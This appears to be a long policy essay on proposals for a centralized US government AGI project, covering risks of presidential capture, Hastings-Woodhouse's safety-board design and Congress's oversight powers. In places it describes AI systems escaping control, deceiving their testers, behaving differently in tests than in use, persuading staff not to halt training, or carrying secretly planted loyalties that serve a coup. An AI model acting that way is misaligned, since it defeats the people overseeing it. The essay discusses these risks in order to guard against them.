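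Having several developers gives less protection against a president than against a disloyal supplier. If one company refuses, officials can take the contract to another that is willing and nearly as good, and its rivals might welcome the business. A refusal matters most when the company is well ahead, or when the dispute becomes public and makes the others hesitate. The number of developers is therefore a poor measure of safety unless they are independent of the White House and at least some are prepared to refuse.

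Involving other countries would also increase the number of people who must agree. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines an AGI project run jointly by several governments. A president would then have to get improper plans past foreign partners as well. Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue the work, and the idea seems remote from a debate about how to beat China.

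### Where Forethought could be wrong

Forethought lists several ways its case against a single project could be wrong. Perhaps only a centralized project could keep its models secure. China might not speed up in response to such a project. Someone might design checks that hold even when the project is very powerful, although Forethought hadn't seen a convincing plan. Its judgment also depends on how it ranks the dangers. It puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which it acknowledges is lower than many people's estimates. A reader who thinks that chance is 50% might accept a good deal of concentrated power in exchange for a more careful developer.

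The disagreement about checks is central to the choice between one project and several. A charter could require a centralized project to sell access to its models or share information with Congress, but these requirements would be government policy, which a later government could drop. A company that stops selling good models loses money to its competitors, whatever the government's policy is. Forethought asks what would make a hugely powerful project keep obeying its charter, and this is the main question for anyone who wants to build a centralized project with legal safeguards.

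Forethought disagrees with people who think this comparison is pointless because centralization will happen anyway, and that reformers should start shaping the single project now. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. For example, if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two developers can split the market and still make money. Antitrust law also works against monopolies, and a government that wants control for security reasons can use contracts. Forethought concluded that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between one project and several.

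### Company heads could do it too

The supporters' point about unelected company heads also applies to capture, and critics mostly accept it. Forethought regards company executives as the greatest source of risk from secret loyalties, and it considers the danger serious even when several companies have similar models. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Each company head is also a single person who decides whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people.

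Davidson is more cautious about how likely a corporate coup is. He told AXRP that the idea is speculative because it has so little precedent. The cases he could think of mostly involved rich American companies in very poor countries, such as the fruit company behind the phrase "banana republic".

The danger posed by company heads is a good reason to regulate AI companies, but it doesn't show that the government should absorb them. For now, the government can investigate a company, and a company can refuse a contract or go to court. A centralized project would remove both checks by putting technical control and legal authority in the same organization. Whoever ended up in charge, whether the president or an ambitious director, would have more power than either has now.

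### A race towards systems nobody can control

Another objection is that nobody would be able to control AGI. The day after the 2024 commission published its report, Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called the proposed project a "suicide race". He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. He reasons that a system better than people at all kinds of thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself very quickly. Nobody has a reliable way to give such a system human goals, and a country in a race won't stop to look for one, so the winner would lose control of the system it built. Tegmark would rather the United States built "Tool AI", meaning systems that strengthen fields such as medicine, science and defense while people keep control.

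He is more certain than the evidence allows. He presents the impossibility of controlling AGI as scientific consensus and calls the loss of control "almost inevitable", but Forethought's estimate of under 10% shows that people who take the danger seriously can disagree widely about its size. He also accuses the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, which is a harsh charge to make against a policy report, even one with basic technical errors.

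Tegmark's argument applies equally to private companies that race each other. If each developer adds a separate chance of building a system that escapes control, merging the companies might reduce the risk. Forethought concedes that a centralized project could ease the race and spend more on safety. Someone who agrees with Tegmark could therefore oppose the commission's plan and still support a single project ordered to go slowly.

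Tegmark's argument also seems to conflict with the fear of capture, since a president can't use a system that nobody can control. Davidson answers on the AXRP podcast that the president only has to believe the system will obey. A leader could seize power with a system that appeared loyal and later lose that power to it. But if everyone knew that the control problem was unsolved, a sensible leader wouldn't trust AI with an army. Davidson accepts that widely known progress on control could make capture more tempting, even though it would reduce the danger Tegmark describes.

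### Apollo as the alternative to the bomb

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, object to the commission's model but accept a large government program. They propose one like the Apollo program. By their figures, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of national output a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion today. But Apollo was public and civilian, and its technology had many other uses, while the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single weapon.

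They argue that a secret military project could make the public distrust AI. Nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, they write, yet the public came to distrust it because of its association with the bomb. They also think AGI will be less like a decisive weapon and more like electricity, so the country that benefits most will be the one that spreads it through its economy. Their program would pay for education, energy, safety research and civilian uses such as health care.

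Chessen and Martell think China might win a race between giant national projects because it excels at building infrastructure. For example, it planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. But Vagle thinks Americans overrate what Beijing can do. Both views count against a Manhattan Project for AI, but for nearly opposite reasons, so a critic can't easily use them together.

An open civilian program would be easier for Congress and journalists to watch than a secret military one. It wouldn't necessarily be harder for a president to control, because the president appoints and can dismiss the head of NASA. Chessen and Martell themselves call expensive models critical national assets that need protection from theft, so some of the program would still be secret, probably the part with the most capable systems. Kuiken also cited Apollo as a model when defending the commission's proposal,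 so calling a project an Apollo program doesn't settle who would have access to it.

Gibbons is more broadly critical of nuclear comparisons, which she says now fill government speeches and debates about AI policy. She finds them useful as a warning against giving one person enormous responsibility. But a bomb does its damage directly, while much of the harm from AI would come later, when other people misuse a model that a company has released. Nuclear history is also a limited guide to dividing control. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to authorize a launch, but the United States lets the president decide alone. Members of Congress have proposed limits on using nuclear weapons first.

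Another difference is that states built nuclear weapons, while private companies build most frontier AI, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language version of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. The Manhattan Project had no competitive bomb industry to take over, so it removed no existing check when it began.

Some writers still want to borrow from nuclear policy. Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, wants to apply its lessons to AI so that people stay accountable for what AI does. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI domestically is the harder and more urgent task, as it was with nuclear weapons, and should come before international frameworks.

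### Which objections apply without a single project

Some of the objections would disappear if the government supported several independent developers. The military would have more than one supplier, rivals could test each other's models, and the public could buy models nearly as good as the best. China would also have less reason to respond with its own centralized project. Chessen and Martell's objections are narrower, and would mostly disappear even with a single program if it were open and under civilian control.

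Tegmark's objection applies to anyone who races to build AGI, including companies that take no government money. A private supplier could also introduce secret loyalties, though they would be harder to find if there were only one supplier.

O'Keefe's concern applies whenever AI replaces government officials, even if an agency just buys a commercial model. He imagines a system that combines data from public cameras, mortgage applications and intelligence sources to identify possible crimes. It might find thousands of real offenses, but a malicious government could use it against its opponents and ignore crimes by its friends. An agency could do this without a national AGI project or even the most capable model on the market. The data and a contract would be enough if no law required someone outside the executive branch to review how officials used the system. Opponents who defeat the Manhattan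 Project proposal will therefore still have to decide what to do about ordinary government purchases of AI.

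## The case for a national project with checks written into its charter

A president might be able to start a national AI project without a new law, so people who agree with the critics may have no say in whether it goes ahead. The Defense Production Act lets the executive branch compel companies to accept contracts for national defense, and it gives the president some control over how materials and services are distributed. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that officials could use the Act to take up so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, even though private labs would still formally exist. It's uncertain whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts, but a president in a hurry could try it.

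More state control also appeals to politicians who agree on little else. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June that both Trump and Senator Sanders were open to partial government ownership of AI companies. Partial ownership is much less than a centralized project, but a government that owned part of every large developer would find it easier to merge them later.

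The third camp therefore wants to design the safeguards before anyone needs them. Officials who set up a project during a crisis will probably use whatever rules are available, and they will have reasons to resist new ones once they are running it. Critics can object that a careful charter makes a dangerous project look respectable, and so makes it more likely. But governments can prepare for a project without wanting one. Forethought advises them to avoid centralizing AI development unless other risks make it necessary, and also to "coup-proof" any plans for a centralized project.

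### Who would learn about a dangerous model

Hastings-Woodhouse based her proposals on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether centralization is likely or desirable. She assumes that the government has already put AGI development into one project under its direct control, and asks how to make that project less dangerous. She worries mainly that people will lose control of a system, or that someone will use it to do enormous harm, for example by designing a biological weapon.

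Her organization chart shows how information would move through the project. Technical teams build and test the models. A safety and alignment team has a separate sub-team for each research approach, since nobody knows yet which will work. Reports of dangerous capabilities go to the project's leadership, which consists of a board and certain executive branch officials. They also go to an internal audit team and a risk-monitoring team, neither of which builds anything. Another division tracks foreign progress and plans for crises. She would keep it strictly apart from the builders so that nobody exaggerates China's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven them to take too many risks.

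The technical teams would report on a fixed schedule, perhaps every quarter, and also whenever a model showed a capability on a list drawn up in advance or "effective compute" grew by a set amount. Effective compute measures the computation behind a model and also counts improvements in efficiency, so a team couldn't avoid reporting by finding a more efficient way to train. The triggers overlap because AI progress is hard to predict, and a model could gain a dangerous skill between two quarterly reports. The capability level that requires a report should also be well below the one that requires a pause, so that the leadership has time to think.

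Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an emergency alert system modeled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Under her proposal, contractors as well as officials could write an alert, and the National Security Agency (NSA) could deliver it to the president and the project's teams at the same time. Under CRITIC's rules in 1979, anyone in government could write a message, but only the NSA could send it to its final destination. If an AI project kept this rule, a single agency could hold back a warning.

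Engineers might also see a danger that isn't on any list, or disagree with their managers about how serious it is. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for them, based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. A three-person panel from outside the employee's chain of command would review the complaint, and the employee could appeal. A surrogate could present the case to keep the employee anonymous. The panel would have to try to resolve the dispute, whereas some agencies' dissent channels only ensure that a manager reads the complaint.

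The law may not protect people who use such a channel. The federal Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower cases, has called the question "untested". Federal law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but the danger from an AI model may be hard to specify before something goes wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This would help an engineer who thinks a model is deceiving its testers, but it would do less for one who sees officials using a reliable model to profile opposition candidates.

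### The power to stop work

Under this design, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run by going to a designated colleague with the authority to stop it at once. Senior staff would take turns in this job and would stay away from the model while they held it, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping. The person who asked for the halt would then have to justify it, perhaps within an hour, to the internal compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior executive official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume.

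A saboteur could abuse the power to halt work by inventing safety concerns. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but she prefers an immediate halt if AI might escape control within hours. A false alarm seems tolerable, since a long pause would need approval from more senior people. Toyota has a similar rule in its factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

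The board is the most important part of the design. Congress would create it by law and give it power to approve or forbid training large models and using them inside the project. Its members would be civilians with expertise in AI risk, and they would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as contractors on site. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb but were not full members.

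Hastings-Woodhouse takes her rules for choosing members largely from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. But the Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, and she wants binding decisions, like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

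Choosing the experts would be harder than it is for nuclear safety. In one survey of 111 AI experts, most hadn't heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who had were more worried. Hastings-Woodhouse wants members who have studied these risks, and suggests recruiting from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and independent research groups such as METR, which tests frontier models. Supporters of a fast project could fairly complain that this would fill the board with people inclined to refuse, but people who had never thought about the danger would judge it poorly.

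Two further teams would inform the board's decisions. The audit team would check that people followed the safety rules and look for ways the precautions could fail, such as a model learning to deceive the tests. The risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of each kind of disaster before every major decision. Its members wouldn't manage any of the risks they measured, because people who have to trade safety against speed may start to make the risk estimates that suit them. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody has a well-established method for making these forecasts.

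These checks depend on people being able to keep up with the work. She calculates that if AI made research 30 times faster, following it could take at least 30 times as many hours of human review. She proposes that the project set a hard limit on how much its own models may speed up development, and that the board be required to approve the plan for using them as researchers.

### A training run above the threshold

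Suppose the board has to approve any model that needs more than four times the effective compute of the last one it allowed, and the project wants to train a model that needs six times as much. Before it begins pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, the technical team must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the work is safe. The model doesn't exist yet, so most of the evidence would have to come from smaller models.

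The risk-monitoring team then estimates how likely the run is to end in loss of control or serious misuse, and how likely a catastrophe is overall. The auditors say whether the team followed the rules. The increase in compute would also trigger a separate report on what the project's models can do, which goes to the board, the executive branch officials, the risk-monitoring team and the auditors.

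Permission requires a supermajority vote of the board. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say how large the board or the supermajority should be, but whether the vote is a meaningful check could depend on both. With five members and a two-thirds rule, four would have to agree. If no party could hold more than three seats, at least one of the four would have to come from outside the largest party. Under the slightly lower threshold of three-fifths, three members of the president's own party could grant permission by themselves.

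If the board approves, training starts, but any engineer can still stop it. The board must vote again after pre-training, again before staff use the model for their own work, and each time they want to connect it to new systems or data.

If the board refused, the run wouldn't start. The team could come back with better evidence, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks watertight safety cases may be impossible for very advanced models, so she expects pauses. If the board believed a danger was real and would last, the project would follow its plan for a long pause. The United States would tell China that it had stopped, ideally share evidence of the dangerous capability, and try to start treaty negotiations.

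Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president order the project to stop training immediately, but not start a run that the board has refused. She doesn't say what happens if officials go ahead anyway, and the project would still have the chips and engineers to do so. A very large run would be hard to hide from a board with access to the data centers, and its members could protest, but she doesn't list Congress or the courts among the recipients of the technical teams' reports. The board would also be of little use if the president could dismiss its members.

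### Rules for using the finished system

Suppose the model passes all these votes, and a White House aide wants it to search tax records for damaging information about opposition candidates. Connecting it to the records would require the board's permission. But Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety as far as possible, partly because she worries that the board could become too powerful. If the model read the records accurately and showed no sign of escaping control, the board might have no grounds to refuse. Her paper leaves concentration of power out of its scope, though she says it deserves serious attention.

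Forethought recommends that government AI serve only legitimate state functions, and not a party or an official's career. It also recommends that the project record who uses its systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power, and share the records with people outside it, including several legislators from every major party. In the tax example, a member of the opposition could then see the aide's request. Forethought also wants the systems to alert independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup.

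Forethought also wants to prevent a president from having far better political advice than everyone else. It recommends releasing AI that is good at strategy publicly where possible. If that isn't safe, auditors, legislators from different parties and other trusted people should have the same access as the president. Military abilities are too dangerous to share so widely, so several government bodies should supervise them instead.

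No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. One safeguard is to put each small group of autonomous weapons under a different junior officer, so that a general or a president would need many people's cooperation. Another is to let large groups of weapons act together only after several officials approve the order, with more approvals required for bigger decisions and perhaps a chance for a court to veto unlawful ones. The first approach would suit a fast-moving war better, and it would restore some of the chances for people to refuse orders, which the critics fear losing. But the groups would have to be quite small. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in.

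The recommendation to buy military AI from several suppliers is harder to reconcile with a centralized project. Buying drones from several factories wouldn't help if all the factories used the project's AI to design them. Forethought suggests using public-private partnerships and letting several organizations sell access to the project's systems. This would widen access, but every seller would offer the same model, including any hidden loyalty in it. Following the recommendation would require the charter to leave at least one capable developer outside the project.

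Other safeguards are meant to make secret loyalties harder to plant. Different human teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. Auditors would see the training data as well as the model. Immediately after training, the project would take a digital fingerprint of the weights and store copies in several safe places, so that people could later check whether the weights had been changed. Fingerprinting takes little effort, but it can't detect a loyalty planted during training, so a test team would also try to insert one secretly to see whether the other safeguards caught it.

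These records would only help overseers who could understand them, so Forethought wants technical expertise in both the executive branch and the legislature. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, proposes a small joint committee of the House and Senate with its own specialist staff and subpoena power, which might sit for only two years. He thinks Congress suits this work because its members hold different views and don't all leave when the administration changes, but the existing committees that would handle AI are large and overburdened.

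Marsh also wants more AI experts in the executive branch, perhaps on loan from universities or in a reserve corps. He acknowledges that they could help the executive take control of the industry, but considers this a minor drawback because the United States is "structurally fairly coup-resistant". He may be underestimating the risk in a government that has already centralized AI development, because he bases his judgment partly on the view that much of the danger comes from the heads of private labs. To be cautious, Congress could hire its own experts first.

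### Safeguards against accidents and against capture

Most of the Hastings-Woodhouse design protects people from a model that behaves in ways its makers didn't intend, but capture usually requires a model that works well. Some safeguards help with both problems, though often not equally.

| Safeguard | Use against accidents | Use against capture |
|---|---|---|
| Capability reports | Early warning of dangerous skills | Little, since misuse may need no new skill |
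| Dissent channel | Engineers can challenge risky decisions | Some, if it also takes complaints about improper orders |
| Staff power to halt training | Quick end to a dangerous run | Little once the model is finished |
| Board votes | Independent review of the evidence | Little while the board judges only technical safety |
| Audit team | Finds precautions that don't work | Useful if auditors look for secret loyalties |
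| Shared records of use | Help investigators find the cause | Strong, if opposition legislators can read them |
| Divided command of military AI | Limits the damage from one bad order | Strong against a sudden coup |

The Hastings-Woodhouse paper does address capture in one part, a plan for an "internal coup", in which a group inside the project tries to seize power. She wants the project to prepare for this in about as much detail as Cold War planners prepared for nuclear war. In her own very short outline, she says the response might require emergency shutdowns or military intervention.

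This could work against a disloyal project director. It offers much less protection against a president, who commands the military and can appoint the people who would carry out the plan. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the planners could work in an office of the Defense Department, which would put them under the president's command too. A better plan would name people outside the executive branch to receive the alarm, such as the leaders of both parties in Congress. The soldiers sent to stop the coup would also need equipment that didn't depend on the project's AI.

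The charter could also require the board to consider the risk of capture. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions concentration of power as one of the risks that a safety case might have to show is below a limit, although she suggests that the project might tolerate more of this risk than of losing control. The board might judge this risk poorly, because she would choose its members for their knowledge of AI, and an expert in deceptive models has no special insight into whether a surveillance program favors one party. It might be better if a second body, including lawyers and people from both parties, made decisions about use and the scientists handled technical safety.

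### Could a leader remove the safeguards first?

The obvious objection to these rules is that a leader who wanted to capture the project would start by removing them. He could, for example, cite national security to stop sharing the records, then exempt his own staff from the rules about use. By the time he did something plainly illegal, nobody would be able to stop him.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards, but thinks they would still substantially reduce the risk of a coup. Some safeguards can't be changed without other people's consent. For example, a government can't rewrite a company's terms of service by itself. Officials who would lose information or a say in decisions also have reasons to resist a safeguard's removal. If safeguards barely slow researchers down, a leader has fewer excuses to abolish them. Many leaders might attempt a coup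 only if they saw an easy opportunity, so preventing the opportunity could be enough. Nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have an interest in rules that would restrain a rival.

The point about opportunists is persuasive because a safeguard can work against them even if it wouldn't survive a determined attack. An official who has to spend months dismantling rules may lose interest or get caught. The argument about terms of service is much weaker for a centralized project, because the government might own the model and write the terms itself. A sitting president also has a fairly good idea of who controls the project now, but might still support limits near the end of a final term, since the next president could belong to the other party.

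Removing a safeguard could itself serve as a warning. If the law required the project to show its records to members of Congress from both parties and the records stopped arriving, those members would know something was wrong, even if they didn't yet know what. This only works if someone outside the project expects the information and the safeguard is a clear legal duty, because a president can quietly drop an internal policy but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

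A statute is also the hardest kind of safeguard to obtain. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, gives the Democrats at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November 2026 elections. Even if all of them supported a charter, they would need four more senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives. A president who wanted money for a project might sign a law that provided it along with the checks, but he would have less reason to bargain if he believed he could rely on the Defense Production Act.

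Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that countries joining a shared project would probably demand checks, because each would fear losing power to the others. An American project would have no such partners, so Congress would have to demand the checks itself.

Congress might find it easier to pass parts of a charter than the whole. Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both chambers might support whistleblower protections for AI staff and mandatory reports of AI incidents to Congress. If these laws covered a government project, engineers who used a dissent channel would be better protected, and Congress would receive some of the reports that would go only to the board and the executive branch under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal. The board's power to refuse a training run would still need a separate law.

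## Whether Congress can learn what the project does and refuse it

Congress could start overseeing a government AI project before passing a charter for it. Existing laws require agencies to tell some members about secret programs, and the Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated. But Congress wrote the disclosure laws with aircraft, satellites and foreign operations in mind, so a project could obey all of them without telling anyone the facts that would reveal capture.

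### How Congress pays for secret work

Congress normally controls a defense or intelligence program through two laws. An authorization act sets what an agency may do and how much it may spend, and an appropriations act provides the money. When the work is secret, committees put the details in classified annexes, and the public sees only a total or a vague entry in a much larger budget. Members outside the committees can usually ask to read an annex in a secure room, but they can't discuss it in public, and many vote on the bill without having read it.

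Special access programs have an even smaller audience. The main law on those in the Defense Department, section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, requires a yearly report to the defense committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and the subcommittees that handle defense spending). The report must briefly describe each program in the budget and give its main milestones, its cost so far and its expected cost over the next few years. The department must also justify each new program's special status and notify the committees at least 30 days before starting it. Members can use that time to complain or begin work on a law, but the program doesn't need their consent.

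If the secretary of defense decides that including certain information in the report would harm national security, he may leave it out and give it, with his reasons, only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, a dozen people at most. He can waive the 30-day wait on the same grounds.

If the Pentagon trained a frontier model in one of these waived programs, the dozen legislators would learn what it cost and when the next version was due. Section 119 wouldn't require the department to tell them who can use the model, whose orders it follows or what anyone has asked it to do. This hardly matters for a stealth bomber, because everyone knows roughly what a bomber is for. But a general-purpose AI system could be used to plan a missile defense or an election campaign, and the cost and milestones in the report would be the same.

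### Which agency runs the project

Different rules would apply if the president put the project elsewhere. Special access programs in the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work have similar requirements, including reports to the same defense committees. A 1993 law requires much the same from most other agencies, including the Energy Department's civilian programs. The Genesis Mission isn't a secret program, so Congress follows it through ordinary budget documents and hearings.

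On paper, intelligence agencies have the broadest duty to inform Congress. The National Security Act requires the head of each agency to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of its activities, including significant planned ones. But the duty is subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, which lets the agency withhold some details. A small White House office that used a model built by an agency would be harder to place under any of these laws.

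A president who wanted less scrutiny could therefore choose the agency overseen by the most convenient committees, or split the work among agencies so that no committee saw all of it. A charter could prevent this by naming the committees that must receive reports, whichever agency holds the model.

### When the government uses the model in secret abroad

Using a model might count as covert action, although building one doesn't. Section 3093 of title 50 defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. The president has to approve each action in a written finding and normally has to report it to the intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence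 committee. He must explain the restriction and reconsider it within 180 days. He can also delay telling any member of Congress, as long as he says why he waited and informs the committees "in a timely fashion", which the law doesn't define.

Many military operations fall outside these rules, because the law exempts traditional military activities and Congress has since added clandestine military operations in cyberspace to that category. If the armed forces used the project's model to disable data centers in China, the Pentagon would normally have to notify the defense committees within 48 hours of the operation. An AI system that works much faster than people do could accomplish a great deal in that time.

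Section 3093 also forbids covert action intended to influence American political processes, public opinion, policies or media. An official who used an intelligence agency's model for a secret persuasion campaign aimed at American voters would probably break this law. But the official would be unlikely to write a finding about it, so the committees would have to learn of it some other way.

Members who hear something alarming in a restricted briefing can't easily act on it. They can object to the president or try to remove the money from the next classified annex, but they can't tell most of their colleagues why. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say on the floor, so a member could reveal the secret there, but doing so might help a foreign enemy, and the member might lose a committee seat.

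Legislators would also have to understand what they heard. Nat Purser, who works on policy at an institute that supports mandatory AI audits, said in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* that more powerful models are harder to oversee, partly because it is harder to tell why they act as they do. A legislator without technical staff would mostly have to trust the project's managers.

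Some pending bills would give Congress more information, though they aren't designed for overseeing a government-led AI project. The draft Great American AI Act would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO) evaluate how agencies are adopting AI and identify laws that unduly burden AI infrastructure, FedScoop reported. That evaluation could count the systems an agency uses without identifying who gives them orders. Representative Trahan is also reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress would learn more about a government project from these requirements only if they applied to federal agencies as well as companies.

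### Why a refusal needs a law

Before 1983, Congress often gave the executive branch a power and let one or both chambers cancel particular uses of it by a vote, called a legislative veto, that didn't need the president's signature. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, an immigration judge had suspended his deportation, and the House had voted to reverse the suspension. The Court ruled that the House had no power to do this, because a vote that changes someone's legal rights is legislation, which both chambers must pass and the president must have the chance to veto. Justice Byron White wrote in dissent that the ruling would undo nearly 200 other legislative veto provisions.

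Congress therefore couldn't write a charter that let the Senate cancel a training run by majority vote. It can still require a report and a waiting period, as section 119 does. To block the run after that, it would need either a bill that the president signs or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

The 2019 dispute over border wall funding shows how difficult this is. The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's approval, but after *Chadha* Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Both chambers voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for the wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override was 248 to 181, 38 short of the required two-thirds.

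### Conditions, deadlines and moved money

Appropriations put Congress in a better position because the president needs a law to get the money. If either chamber refuses to pass one, he has nothing to veto. Congress can also attach conditions. It could forbid an agency to spend any of the money on connecting a model to tax records, or hold back part of the budget until officials provide a report. In December 2025, for example, the annual defense policy act held back a quarter of the travel budget of the defense secretary's office until the Pentagon gave Congress unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats.

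A sunset date, when a program's legal authority expires, also helps opponents because they only have to block a renewal. In March 2020 a power to collect business records for national security investigations lapsed when the House, the Senate and Trump couldn't agree on new terms. But officials could still use it in investigations that had already begun, and an AI project's lawyers would ask for a similar exception. The project would also still have the model weights after its authority ended, so the law would need to specify who should take them or whether to destroy them.

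Congress has refused to fund a somewhat similar project before. Total Information Awareness was a Pentagon research program, started after the September 11 attacks, to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal data. Congress cut off its funds in 2003 after a public outcry. The law made an exception for some foreign intelligence tools, with the details in a classified annex, and journalists later reported that parts of the research had moved to an office linked to the NSA.

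Agencies can also move money that Congress granted for something else. Pentagon appropriations acts usually let the department transfer several billion dollars a year, and by custom it asks the defense committees first. The committees can't enforce this custom, because under *Chadha* a committee can't veto a transfer. In 2019 the Pentagon moved $2.5 billion towards the border wall over the objections of House committees.

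### The disputes over withheld funds

In 2025 and 2026 the administration also challenged Congress's power of the purse by not spending money that Congress had provided. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president can ask Congress to cancel funds and can withhold them for up to 45 days of its session while Congress considers the request. If Congress doesn't agree, he must release them. The GAO found in 2025 that the administration had broken this law several times, including by withholding money for electric vehicle chargers and medical research.

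In late August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. Much of this money would expire on 30 September, before Congress's 45 days to consider the request were over, so it could lapse without a vote. The Supreme Court let him keep about $4 billion frozen while a lawsuit continued, and the deadline passed.

The disputes spread to science funding. Congress rejected most of Trump's proposed cuts to science agencies, but the administration still appeared to be withholding money at several of them, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat likely to lead the House science committee from January, accuses agencies of holding money back to move it to "their own pet projects". She wants to write spending laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent".

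A president can close a program by withholding its funds, but to spend them on a data center that Congress refused to fund, he must also transfer them. During the October 2025 government shutdown, the administration said it would transfer about $8 billion in unspent military research funds to pay troops. Congress had little desire to contest this because few members wanted soldiers to go unpaid. A private donor gave another $130 million toward the troops' pay. An AI project could also draw on unspent funds and private contributions, especially since companies have already pledged computing power and access to models for the Genesis Mission.

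Even so, a president would struggle to fund a frontier project this way, because it would need many billions of dollars every year. Running an existing model for a few officials would cost far less than training a new one. Congress's control of funding is therefore a better check on building the system than on misusing it. A president could also weaken a charter's other safeguards by withholding money. If the project's board and auditors received their budgets through the executive branch, a president could leave them without staff while the engineers kept working.

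### O'Keefe's approval procedure

O'Keefe wants to reverse the default, so that Congress could refuse a deployment by doing nothing. Congress would first pass a law listing "Protected Use Cases", the government functions where AI could most endanger the constitutional order and where later remedies would do little good. He suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country, but doesn't offer a complete list. Many agencies could remain entirely exempt.

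The law would then forbid AI in the protected uses unless a statute allowed it. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 similarly bars the regular military from domestic law enforcement without express permission. Congress would allow some less dangerous systems in advance, such as narrow AI, which O'Keefe thinks is unlikely to displace civil servants on a destabilizing scale.

For anything else, the executive branch would send Congress a detailed proposal describing the system, the models behind it, its safeguards and its test results. The proposal would also say who could use the system, for what purposes, and how overseers could check on them. It would specify which later changes were acceptable, so that a security patch could go ahead but officials couldn't adapt the software to a riskier use. Congress could add conditions during negotiations, such as regular reports, an expiry date or a rule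 that breaking any safeguard cancels the approval. Both chambers would then vote on an ordinary bill. If it became law, that one deployment could go ahead and the ban would still cover every other system.

*Chadha* doesn't bar this procedure, because the approval is itself a law. O'Keefe prefers the procedure to detailed rules written in advance because legislators can't foresee every choice a developer will make, and an AI system that followed the law could still exploit its gaps. He thinks Congress would find it easier to judge a particular system, much as senators at a confirmation hearing judge a nominee's character as well as formal qualifications. The comparison slightly overstates how well Congress could judge a system, because a nominee has a public record of years of conduct, while an AI system might behave differently in tests than in use.

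Federal employees who willfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who willfully helped them. O'Keefe's model is the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated. That precedent is discouraging, since nobody is known to have gone to prison under the act. The Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and the president could pardon people who had followed his orders. Vendors might be more cautious, because an illegal contract could damage the rest of their business, but a centralized project that did its own engineering might not need vendors.

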